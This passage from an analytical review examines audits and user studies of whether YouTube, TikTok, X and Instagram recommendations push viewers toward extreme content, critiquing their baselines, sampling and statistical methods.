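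A chronological feed is a suitable baseline for a platform like Twitter, where people choose whom to follow, but on YouTube a list of every new video would be useless. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline after 2016, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used them as a control group. Even so, time order isn't neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that it favours accounts that post often, offers no defence against spam and can show more borderline content than a ranked feed.

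A baseline of the channels and accounts a user already follows has a different weakness, since people may have found them through recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that this happens. If a recommender leads someone to subscribe to an extreme channel, this baseline treats the channel as the person's own choice.

Researchers also compare different kinds of accounts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X, compares what left- and right-leaning accounts saw with what politically balanced accounts saw. This can show whether the system treats partisans differently, but it would not detect an effect that made everyone's feed more extreme by the same amount. Pecher and colleagues used cooking as a neutral topic on TikTok, which helps separate how the system treats vaccines or politics from ordinary personalization. But this comparison can't show how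 extreme a user's feed would have been without TikTok's recommendations.

The user's own choices are the baseline that best fits the dispute between Tufekci and Goodrow, but they are also the hardest to observe. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated this baseline with bots that kept replaying a real person's viewing. People's current choices may still reflect what a recommender showed them years ago, so this baseline could understate the recommender's effect.

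Even when a researcher knows everything about the system, the verdict can depend on how users choose what to consume. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated 600 users and 600 items, of which 75, or 12.5%, were far-right. When users started with one far-right item and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over twenty steps, above the 12.5% they would get by picking from the catalogue at random. But when users followed their own tastes, they consumed less far-right content than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue according to the same tastes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the system reduced exposure to extreme content. They tried only one set of parameters and offer the simulation as proof that both results can occur in one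 system, not as a model of YouTube.

### Tracing extreme viewers backwards

Looking for escalation by tracing viewers of extreme content back to what they watched before can also mislead, because it selects people by their outcome. In the invented system, once the shares have settled, about 61% of the paths that arrive at an extreme item come from a partisan one, which looks like a pipeline from partisan to extreme content. But only 5% of partisan items lead to an extreme item at the next step. And 80% of the paths that leave extreme items go to partisan ones, so someone who traced former viewers of extreme content would find an equally strong pipeline in the other direction.

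*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) tracks commenters both backward and forward in time across the white-nationalist Alt-right and two milder groups of channels, the Alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web. About 40% of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels. Of the people who commented only on the milder channels in 2017, and whose later comments the researchers could track, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, most of them just once or twice. The 40% came from a starting group of 1.25 million people and several earlier groups, so that figure is a poor measure of the risk that any one person in those groups would move to Alt-right videos.

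The forward figure is also limited because the researchers chose people with no Alt-right comments, so exposure started at zero and could not fall, just as it does from a mainstream seed. They didn't track how many Alt-right commenters moved to milder channels. Their comparison with people who had commented only on large media channels is more informative. Only about 5% of that group went on to comment on Alt-right videos, so the milder channels' audience was clearly more likely to make the move. That could be because of the audience's tastes, though, and comments don't show whether a recommendation led anyone there.

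### When the supply changes

Extreme recommendations can also become more common because there is more extreme content to recommend. If extreme videos go from 1% to 2% of a catalogue, even a system that picks at random will show twice as many. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways* found that Alt-right channels had published relatively little before 2016. Some channels also changed subject. The Golden One, a popular Alt-right channel, at first posted mostly about working out and video games, then gradually became more political. A fan who watched everything it posted would have seen increasingly extreme content even without a recommender.

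In January 2026, four of Pecher and colleagues' TikTok accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics. Over nine days, the balance of the videos TikTok showed them moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, where −1 would mean that every political video opposed the right. The team thinks news events may explain some of this. In their earlier run, the number of political videos jumped at the same times for accounts on opposite sides, which also suggests that the news had an effect. A researcher could check this by opening new accounts throughout the study. If an account opened in March gets as much extreme content on its first day as one that has been watching since January, the older account's history probably didn't cause the rise.

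### Steps and months

A bot that watches five minutes of each video can follow a path of twenty recommendations in less than two hours. A person who watches two videos a day also reaches twenty after ten days, but she probably starts each day from the homepage or a search, so she never gets past the first few steps of any path. In the invented system, someone who starts from a mainstream item each day and follows three recommendations never faces more than a 1.3% chance of an extreme item at any step, so an audit to depth 20 would overstate how often she sees extreme items.

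A test can also miss real escalation, since extremity that doesn't rise over 60 steps in two days could still rise over a year. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They doubt that this changed the recommendations much, but can't rule it out. A test that short also can't detect changes that take months, such as creators making stronger videos or the user's own views shifting.

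### Averages that hide a few people

Suppose 20 users out of 1,000 move 0.5 towards the extreme on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 980 each move 0.01 the other way. The average change is 0.0002, which almost any study would report as no effect. In Le Merrer and colleagues' simulated recommender, the expected share of B videos across all users stays at 10%, but about one user in ten ends up seeing only B videos. Stray and colleagues suggest that recommenders may likewise have small effects on most people and occasionally much larger ones on a few, which current research could miss.

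For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each operated by a language model playing one of 14 personas. Changing the age, gender or location that X could see made almost no difference on average. But for individual personas, the same change sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the amount of certain kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as chance alone would produce, so roughly half of the significant ones may be flukes.

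Studying only the few people who rose can again mean selecting by outcome. If a million people followed the fixed-odds system from mainstream seeds, about 22,000 would be at an extreme item at depth 20, and some of their paths would look like clear cases of radicalization. But only about 16% of those 22,000 would be at an extreme item three steps later. A researcher therefore has to define the subgroup before looking at the results, or check whether the people who rose in one period keep rising in the next, and needs a large sample if the subgroup is small.

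### Exposure without escalation

Extreme content may be a concern even when the rise is only drift to the average. A newcomer who goes from 0 to 2.2% will still see about two extreme videos in every hundred, and they are just as extreme whatever the cause of the rise. For the worst material, this exposure seems to matter more than whether the rise counts as escalation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* holds that amplifying overtly harmful content is undesirable "in an absolute sense", whatever the comparison. Following recommendations can also increase total extreme viewing across the platform, as it eventually will in the invented system if fewer than 2.2% of paths start from extreme items.

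Whether exposure does harm is separate from whether it escalates. A single video that explains how to build a bomb could be dangerous without leading to anything stronger. Recommendations can also escalate without hurting anyone, as with Tufekci's jogger. The remedies differ too. Letting users delete their watch history would achieve nothing in the fixed-odds system, which doesn't keep one. Halving the chance that a mainstream or partisan item leads to an extreme one, and showing mainstream items instead, would cut the long-run share of extreme items from 2.2% to about 1%.

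## What audits of recommendation paths have found

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020), the best-known early audit, tracked commenters and mapped where YouTube's recommendations could lead. It found that a viewer could reach extremist channels through recommendations even without personalization. Because the study collected recommendations without a watch history, it couldn't show what YouTube would suggest to someone who already watched such channels.

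Many similar audits followed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, attributes researchers' focus on YouTube to its data interface, which used to make such audits easy but no longer does. Most auditors now use accounts that watch videos, and record the recommendations those accounts receive.

### 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube

Haroon and colleagues gave each of their 100,000 sock puppets a political viewing history before testing it. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one band of the team's Twitter-based slant score: very left, left, centre, right or very right. After this training, the team recorded the puppet's homepage and had the puppet follow the Up Next recommendations for 20 steps, starting from a randomly chosen training video.

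The homepages clearly tended to match the puppets' leanings. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right puppets and a very-left one for 58.0% of very-left puppets. A very-left puppet still had a 16% chance of seeing a right or very-right video first, and a very-right puppet had an 8% chance of seeing a left or very-left one first. Puppets that had watched centrist videos were more likely to get a video from the right (44%) than from the centre (30%).

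Following the recommendations changed less. Among very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level at depth 1, then fell to about 1.3 times by depth 20. Haroon and colleagues describe this as an increase deeper in the path, which is true compared with the seed but not with depth 1. Among very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly stable.

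The partisan videos themselves became only slightly more extreme. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the very-left videos that very-left puppets saw went from −0.75 to −0.79, and the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets saw went from +0.77 to +0.79. The team considers these changes statistically significant but too small to matter much.

Each average covered only videos in the puppet's own band, so the very-right average could rise by at most 0.23. It rose by 0.02, and the average on the left moved by 0.04 out of a possible 0.25. Even allowing for the limits of the scale, the slant of the videos recommended to the most partisan puppets escalated little. The share of very-right videos also dropped after the first step, which supports the same conclusion.

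The team found no rise in extremity for the left, centre and right groups, but this average is close to useless for these milder puppets because it can't detect a move from mild to extreme content, which is what Tufekci complained about. If YouTube led a right puppet from videos at +0.4 to videos at +0.8, the new videos would fall outside the band from +0.2 to +0.6 and drop out of the average, which could remain unchanged.

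The team also measured the share of recommendations from 4,150 channels that expert lists class as problematic, a mixed group that includes both QAnon and socialist channels. This share rose more than the team's other measure, from 1.2% at depth 1 to 2.5% at depth 10, then declined. By the end, 36.1% of the puppets had received at least one such recommendation. Those puppets received an average of about 2.5, out of roughly 80 recommendations.

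A doubling sounds like escalation, but some rise was almost guaranteed. The training videos, which also supplied the seeds, included none of these channels, so every path started at zero and could only go up. To separate escalation from drift to YouTube's average, the team would have needed some paths that started on problematic channels. Its totals suggest that drift explains a good deal. Over the whole path, problematic channels supplied about 1.4% of the recommendations to very-right puppets and 1.0% of those to centrist puppets, so most of this exposure did not depend on a partisan history. (Both figures are low compared with the percentages by depth, so the team presumably calculated the two from different totals.)

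There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the expert lists covered a smaller share of the channels at greater depths. The team therefore probably missed more problematic channels the deeper it went, and the decline after depth 10 may not be real. Since one bias adds to the rise and the other hides part of it, the doubling doesn't show whether YouTube was pushing the puppets towards these channels.

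Two smaller tests examined how watch history affected YouTube's recommendations. In the first, the team trained just over thirty puppets on MSNBC alone and a similar number on Fox News alone. Almost all the top homepage recommendations matched the channel's politics, but only about one in eight homepage recommendations came from the channel itself. The recommendations were apparently based on the political side the puppets favoured rather than the channel they watched. In the second, just over thirty puppets watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video, with some from the centre. Their homepages leaned heavily to the right.

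### Real users who click as instructed

Brown and colleagues used real people's viewing histories instead of the ones researchers make up for sock puppets. In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 American YouTube users, who logged into their own accounts and installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each participant started from one of 24 videos, which included non-political videos and political ones from across the spectrum. Some participants then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second suggestion.

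Brown and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to choose for themselves what to click or to follow fixed rules. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than everyone else, but only when they chose for themselves. Because assignment was random, the Republicans in both conditions should have had similar watch histories. They differed in what they clicked during the session, so the team attributes the mild echo chamber mainly to users' behaviour.

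This reverses part of the team's earlier conclusion. Brown and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2022 working paper that the algorithm itself pushed people into mild echo chambers. That version had 527 participants, all of whom followed fixed rules, and it found a small difference between liberals and conservatives in the same condition where the 2026 version finds none between Republicans and others. The 2022 version groups people by ideology and the 2026 version by party, which may explain some of the conflict. Either way, the effect was small, and the larger sample deserves more weight.

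The recommendations depended much more on the current video than on the person watching it. The video's ideology strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations, whether or not participants chose freely. Earlier videos quickly lost their influence, and the last two mattered most. The team calls this a content rabbit hole, which on its own involves no rise in extremity. A system that always recommends something similar to the current video can lead a viewer away from extreme videos as easily as towards them.

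On average, as participants followed more recommendations, the content they were shown covered a narrower ideological range and became moderately conservative, whatever their own politics. The team found no evidence that the system led Democrats towards the far left or Republicans towards the far right.

An echo chamber reflects the user's own views, so recommendations that drift in the same direction for everyone don't create one. Suppose a liberal's recommendations start at an average of −0.5 and a strong conservative's at +0.8, and after 20 steps both average +0.3. The liberal now hears mostly from her opponents, and the conservative hears from milder people on his own side. The gap between them has closed from 1.3 to zero, whereas two echo chambers would have maintained or widened it. A centrist who started at 0 would now see more partisan content even though she had shown no taste for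 it. People may reasonably object to a platform that tilts everyone to the right, but they would be objecting to political bias rather than to echo chambers.

The bias may come from YouTube's library rather than its ranking. In its summary for Brookings, the team offered two explanations that it could not tell apart. YouTube may pick conservative videos from a balanced library, or the library may lean conservative and the recommendations reflect it. In the second case, recommendations would be drifting toward the platform's average. This drift could also explain some of the narrowing, because the team chose seeds from across the spectrum, and the range shrinks when paths from scattered starting points converge.

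Averages can hide a few people whose recommendations differ from the rest, so the team also examined the 527 individual paths in the earlier version. It counted a path as an extremist rabbit hole if its recommendations became more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations and varied little. Fourteen people, or about 3%, met this test. The Brookings article rightly notes that 3% of YouTube's audience would be a lot of people. But if recommendations just resemble the current video, a few paths will reach an extreme and stay there for a while by chance. To show that the system had pushed these fourteen people there, the team would have needed to test whether they reached an extreme again from a different seed.

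All of these findings come from one session per person, during a presidential election season, with volunteers who do not represent YouTube's users as a whole. Effects that build up over months would not appear in a single session.

### A news section that starts at the extremes

Recommendations can include a lot of far-left and far-right political content without becoming more extreme as a user follows them. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of YouTube's "National News" section between January and April 2022, during the French presidential campaign. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, a browser with no history opened a random video from the section, played it for about five minutes, and then let autoplay choose the next four.

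Among videos by politicians with a clear party label, those from the far left received 444,116 recommendations and those from the far right 150,927. The centre, moderate left and moderate right together received 1,415. The far left and far right already dominated at the first step, and their dominance grew only slightly over the next four. Still, watching a far-left politician multiplied the odds of being recommended another by about 7, and watching a far-right politician did so by about 14. Figeac and colleagues conclude that the starting mix explains the prominence of the extremes better than anything that happened along the path.

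The exact counts are doubtful. Another part of the paper gives only about 303,000 recommendations for the category that should contain all these politicians' videos, and the analysis of political leaning uses about 88,000 for the far left. In every version, though, the far left and far right vastly outnumbered the moderates. Some of that reflects which politicians make videos. Only nine of the thousand most recommended channels belonged to left, centrist or neutral figures, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the team classes as far left, had one of the prominent channels. The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether YouTube favoured the extremes or just recommended what was available. It also labelled politicians by party, so a far-right deputy's calm explanation of pension rules counts as far-right content.

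Between the first and fifth steps of the sessions, recommendations of established television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 28.6%, while those of politicians and YouTube's own creators rose by 27.5%. A viewer who let the videos run would have moved away from professional journalism, but not necessarily toward more extreme videos.

### Two weeks of TikTok

TikTok users swipe through a single feed instead of choosing from a list of suggestions beside each video. How long they watch, what they like and what they save all affect what comes next. An audit of TikTok therefore measures how recommendations change over days instead of over steps in a recommendation path.

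Pecher and colleagues ran 68 TikTok accounts in the United States, most of them in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Each account first searched for an assigned topic, such as vaccination from an anti-vaccine point of view, and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. After a day's pause, the account scrolled the For You feed for up to an hour a day, for up to 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's caption and transcript to decide whether it matched the topic. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two. Most accounts also treated cooking videos as a match, to test whether TikTok recommended a harmless interest more readily than a divisive one.

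When an account had started with both interests, its feed became almost entirely cooking videos. In a second group of 32 accounts, which started with only the divisive topic, the outcome depended on the topic. Each topic had eight accounts. Over 15 days, the climate accounts saw a total of 6 videos about climate change, while the vaccination accounts saw 126 about vaccination, the flat-earth accounts 735 about flat earth, and the politics accounts 5,117 about politics. Cooking videos gradually displaced the first three topics, but in the politics accounts they levelled off at about a quarter of the feed. Hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally popular, so popularity doesn't fully explain the difference.

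For conspiracy theories and health misinformation, the recommendations were close to the reverse of a radicalization pathway. Accounts that had liked and bookmarked 25 anti-vaccine videos saw an average of 2 more in the following two weeks. An odd side effect was that accounts that had asked for videos debunking the flat earth saw hardly any, while accounts that had asked for flat-earth videos saw some debunking.

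Politics looked more like an echo chamber in the loose sense. Accounts mostly got videos from the side they had started with, and only occasionally from the other. The balance didn't change over the 15 days, except for the four accounts that watched both sides, which drifted slightly further against the political right. Pecher and colleagues point out that audits around the 2024 election had found TikTok favouring the right. A lean that changes direction within about a year may come more from the news, or from what people are posting, than from a fixed preference in the software. The team recorded only which side a video took, so the audit can't show whether the politics accounts were shown angrier or more radical videos from their own side.

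TikTok also orders the comments under each video, and Yan and Wu tested whether it does so differently for people with different politics. They trained 20 accounts by having them search for partisan channels and watch 50 videos a day for three days, then kept the 17 whose feeds suggested that TikTok had classified them as left- or right-leaning. On 65 neutral videos about the 2024 election, accounts from both sides saw almost the same comments, with an average overlap of more than 92%. But the order differed sharply on about a quarter of the videos, so a person who reads only the first few comments could get a partisan selection, though in most cases they would see much the same discussion as everyone else.

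### AI agents as simulated users

The accounts in these TikTok audits behaved very simply. Some newer audits use a language model to predict what a particular kind of person would do with each item, which is meant to make the results more realistic.

*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most personal audit so far, imitated two real people. The researchers recorded 1,719 videos that two volunteers came across on short-video platforms and what they did with each, and an AI interviewer asked the volunteers about their habits. The researchers then trained an agent to imitate each volunteer and gave it a new account on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 videos, the number of different categories in a stretch of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

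The team also tested whether an agent could change its feed by changing its behavior. After 400 videos on an account, the team reversed the agent's tastes, so that it lingered on what it used to skip. The team then compared the mix of categories before and after, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common). Bilibili's mix changed the most, scoring 0.34 and 0.27 for the two agents. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, scored 0.29 for one agent but only 0.11 for the other, whose feed stayed much the same.

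This is evidence of narrowing, which can happen without escalation, and the categories were ones such as comedy, science and shooting games. The agent also imitated the volunteers only roughly. The first volunteer watched a video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the agent's guesses of viewing time were off by an average of 5.1 seconds. For the second, the average viewing time was 21.9 seconds and the average error was 19.1. Zhao and colleagues' agent did better than an untrained language model for the first volunteer, but by this measure hardly any better for the second, so the 40% figure in particular may be weak evidence of what would have happened to the real person.

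Morosini and colleagues used agents on a much larger scale in their audit of X after the 2024 election. For each of the 1,120 accounts, GPT-4o read every post and decided whether the account's persona, which the team had built from census data and a survey of political types, would like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on. The accounts spent half their sessions on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the algorithmic feed:

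| Posts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −1% (could be chance) | −17% |
| Toxic | +80% | −4% (could be chance) |
| Polarizing | +37% | +26% |

The algorithm showed right-leaning accounts more posts from their own side and fewer from the other, which is what people usually mean by an echo chamber. It showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts and far more toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues recognize that a rule promoting right-leaning posts to everyone would explain most of this. The toxic posts are harder to explain with such a rule, and they resemble the pattern Epstein and colleagues suspected, in which X shows people posts that annoy them.

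Across all accounts, toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but that was an increase from 3.9% of posts to only a little over 5%. X also influenced the chronological feed, because the agents had picked the accounts they followed from a page of X's suggestions. The audit compares the two feeds over the same 24 days and doesn't report whether the gap between them grew. It provides a good baseline for what the algorithm adds, but it doesn't test whether recommendations grow more extreme.

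### What one new Instagram account can show

In 2026, several people opened new Instagram accounts and described alarming results, which need more careful reading than the large audits do.

In November, the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, opened an Instagram account that followed only Instagram's own official account. The group searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated clip of Jews in a synagogue worshipping the Antichrist. According to the group's report, *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), the feed became almost entirely antisemitic in less than an hour. The group had spent that time watching a series of antisemitic videos, according to Harrison Dupré's *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026).

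The same reporter then ran her own test. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, Harrison Dupré (2026) searched for words such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", opened some of the hateful posts in the results and looked through the accounts behind them. She didn't like or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in her feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. By the end of the day, the feed also included racist pseudoscience, misogyny and praise for Nazi book burning.

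Meta, which owns Instagram, said the Nexus Project's report contained inaccuracies and misrepresented the company's rules. It also said the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed the same since 2025. Meta told Harrison Dupré that opening an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

Meta has a point about how typical these accounts are, but one account is enough to show that Instagram's software can fill a feed with Nazi propaganda for someone who hadn't liked or followed any of it. Steady prevalence doesn't rule this out, because an average over billions of views can stay flat while a small number of feeds fill up. Meta's figures also include only content that Meta judges to break its rules, and the Nexus Project says that when it reported videos, it was quickly told that they broke none.

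These accounts are much weaker evidence of escalation. The worst material was near the top of the first search, so there was hardly any milder stage to escalate from. The feed then quickly filled with more of what the account had been watching, which is an echo chamber in the loose sense. The spread from antisemitism to book burning and race science suggests movement towards stronger or more varied hatred, but Harrison Dupré didn't count or rate the posts, and nobody ran a comparison account that searched for "church" or skipped the hateful results.

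*Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026), a report for the Combat Antisemitism Movement, describes an earlier test that avoided searching for anything Jewish. In May 2026, Marks used two new accounts, one following popular wellness creators and the other following fitness creators. Both engaged only with mainstream posts over three 45-minute sessions. Marks rated the recommended videos from level 1 (distrust of institutions) to level 4 (explicit antisemitism). Coded or explicit antisemitism made up 19 of the 59 videos recorded on the wellness account and 17 of the 71 on the fitness account, where all 17 seem to have come on the third day.

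That looks like a real rise from a mild starting point, and the design comes closer to testing Tufekci's claim than the other two do. But the percentages may not describe the whole feed. Fifty-nine videos is very few for more than two hours of short clips, and the fitness account has no recorded videos for its first session. Marks may have recorded only videos at level 1 or above, in which case a third of the *conspiratorial* videos were antisemitic, not a third of everything Instagram showed. The software may also have counted stopping to copy a video's link as interest. Because there was no control account, the difference between the first and third days could be due to either the accounts' histories or that week's popular videos.

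Tests with only a few accounts reveal little about how often feeds become extreme. If n accounts set up in the same way all end up with extreme feeds, a rough calculation rules out, at the usual 95% level, any true rate below 0.05 to the power 1/n. That limit is 5% for one account, 22% for two and 86% for twenty. So even if both of Marks's accounts count as clear cases, the same thing might happen to only a quarter of such accounts. The calculation also assumes that testers publish the cases where feeds don't become extreme, but a reporter who gets that result probably has no story.

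### Viewers who don't follow the rule

Nearly all these audits used accounts that followed a rule, so they show what would happen to people who followed the same rule. Haroon and colleagues' puppets took every recommendation, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. If real viewers took each suggestion half the time, independently of their earlier choices, only about one in a thousand would take ten in a row as the puppets did.

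The rule that accounts follow can also affect whether an audit finds any personalization. In Yan and Wu's pilot, TikTok's recommendations hardly changed when accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan videos. The accounts had to search for partisan channels first. Pecher and colleagues' accounts were much more active, liking and bookmarking every video that matched their interests, while the two real people whom Zhao and colleagues recorded liked 6.5% of the videos they saw. The AI agents on X were less mechanical, but they too followed instructions, including one that encouraged them to interact with at least one post in five.

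Real people would not necessarily see milder content than the accounts that followed a fixed rule. In Brown and colleagues' study, Republicans' recommendations became more conservative than other people's only when they were free to choose what to watch. Someone who prefers extreme material can pick the most extreme video on every list, so an audit that always takes the first suggestion would understate how extreme the videos she reaches could be.

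## What real users watch, with and without recommendations

Real people search, open links from friends, return to channels they like and close the tab when they get bored, rather than taking the top suggestion twenty times in a row. Several teams have recorded what people watch on YouTube. They found that few people watch far-right videos, and that a small, committed audience does most of the viewing of those videos. It is harder to say how much of that viewing YouTube's recommendations caused.

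### Four years of viewing, 2016 to 2019

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records from the research company Nielsen for 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The records included about 21 million YouTube views on desktop computers. Three of the four years came before YouTube's 2019 changes, so this is one of the few large studies of YouTube as it was when Tufekci wrote about it.

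The team reasoned that if recommendations were leading people to the far right, far-right videos should turn up more often late in a viewing session, when YouTube had had more chances to recommend them. But in sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos appeared almost evenly throughout, with slightly more near the start. The team also expected far-right videos to make up a larger share of long sessions than of short ones, but longer sessions had a smaller share of political videos of every kind.

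This test can only detect escalation within a single session, and 80% of sessions consisted of one video. If someone had watched one video a day for a year, each a little more extreme than the last, the test would have missed it.

The team also tracked which kind of political channel people mostly watched each month. Most people kept watching the same kind. In an average month, about 4% of those who mainly watched right-wing channels moved to far-right ones. But the far-right audience shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, so at least as many people must have been leaving it as joining. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time still rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. Their regular viewers may have become more committed, or just started watching on YouTube what they used to watch elsewhere.

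Users were on another YouTube video immediately before 36% of far-right views and on a page outside YouTube before 41%. The team separately counted the YouTube homepage, which came before 8%. The homepage is also full of recommendations, so recommendations could have led to about 44% of far-right views. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-wing channels is 51%, which suggests that far-right viewing depended somewhat less on recommendations than mainstream left-wing viewing did.

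### Counting rabbit holes

The Nielsen records show what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. Chen and colleagues recorded both, using a browser extension that their 1,181 participants kept installed for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. They recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong racial or gender resentment in a 2018 survey, then weighted the sample to resemble the adult population.

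They defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel is of a more extreme type than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant does not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
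| The participant does not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The extension recorded about 1.1 million visits, so 0.01% is roughly 110 visits. Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions on the way to an extremist channel.

These conditions match critics' account, in which YouTube leads an unsuspecting viewer to something more extreme than she asked for. But they apply to single steps, so the count is a weak measure of escalation over time. A person who goes from a cookery video to one Joe Rogan interview and never watches him again meets all four conditions, while someone who already subscribes to an extremist channel and follows recommendations to ten worse ones meets only the first.

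Viewers moved from alternative to extremist videos about as often as they moved in the other direction, so the traffic gives no sign of a push towards extremist channels. An alternative video came just before 3.8% of extremist views, while an extremist video came just before only 0.8% of alternative views. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people rarely move from more to less extreme content, but alternative channels had almost six times as many views. Out of every 100,000 views on YouTube, about 510 were of extremist channels, and 3.8% of those is 19 moves from alternative to extremist videos. About 2,960 were of alternative channels, and 0.8% of those is 24 moves from extremist to alternative videos.

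### Who watches extremist channels, and how they get there

About 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views. Hostility towards women, measured in the 2018 survey, strongly predicted viewing. The team's model predicts about five seconds a week of extremist videos for the least hostile participants and 51 minutes for the most hostile, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 minutes to nearly 6 hours. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but only when the model left out hostility towards women.

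Viewing in 2020 can't have caused attitudes that people already had in 2018, but earlier viewing could have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's old recommendations may have introduced some of these people to such channels and added to their resentment.

Viewers came from outside YouTube for 47% of views of extremist channels and 52% of views of alternative channels, compared with 42% for mainstream news. They had visited small social networks with loose rules, such as Gab and 4chan, just before 9% of views of extremist channels.

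The recommender still contributed to the rest. When someone watched an extremist video, 41% of the suggestions beside it were other extremist videos. People who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55% of all recommendations to such channels and made 51% of the clicks on them. Many of these people were probably already watching similar videos, which would exclude them from the rabbit-hole count.

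Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound, for several reasons. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers, so it missed viewing on phones. People who watch a lot of fringe material are hard to recruit. Some of the people most open to such channels may have found and subscribed to them before 2019, and the third and fourth conditions would exclude those people. Extremist channels missing from the expert lists would also lower the count. So 3.0% is a minimum for the share of people who took such a step in those months, but not for the share YouTube radicalized, since some people may have taken one step and gone no further.

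### Bots that copy a real viewer

For their 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined real histories with bots to estimate what the recommender adds to a person's viewing. From a newer Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans, they found 4,583 who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos between October 2021 and December 2022. They then selected 125 stretches of 120 videos, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist political videos and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right ones. For each stretch, they did the following:

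1. Four bots, each logged in to an account with no watch history, watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so YouTube had the same record of all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three watched 60 recommended videos instead. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked at random from the first 30 suggestions there, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
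4. The team compared the slant of what the control watched with the slant of what each of the other bots watched.

For example, if the control's videos averaged +0.15 and those of the bot taking top suggestions averaged +0.10, the person's own viewing would be 0.05 further right than the recommendations.

The team completed 1,304 runs, repeating the test up to three times for each stretch. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control, whichever rule they followed. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. In the team's statistical model, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Twenty of them would widen it by about 0.05, a large change given that the standard deviation between videos is 0.08.

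The gap also stayed the same size over the 60 steps, so the recommendations did not become more extreme relative to the person's own viewing. This is close to a direct test of escalation, because it compares the two at each step. The results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left videos, and when the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

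The bots also help explain a pattern in the older Nielsen records. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later watched about 30 seconds more of such videos per day than similar people who had not. The binge seems to have reflected a change in their tastes, rather than causing YouTube to recommend more of the same. When the bots copied people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row, the gap between the person's later viewing and the recommendations grew.

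In the team's other experiment, bots watched videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. For bots that had watched 30 far-right viewer's videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the list beside each video after about 30 of the centrist's videos. A few were still on the homepage after 90. A person who watched two videos a day would take about two weeks to watch 30. The bots stopped watching far-right videos completely, and someone who still watched one now and then would probably keep seeing more of them.

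### Does the control show what people would choose for themselves?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mainly determine what they see, and that recommendations have a moderating effect, if any. This goes further than the experiment can support, because the control copied the history of a real person who had chosen those videos on YouTube, often while the site was suggesting what to watch. The experiment therefore compares someone who chooses among recommendations, and also uses searches and links, with a bot that takes whatever its rule selects.

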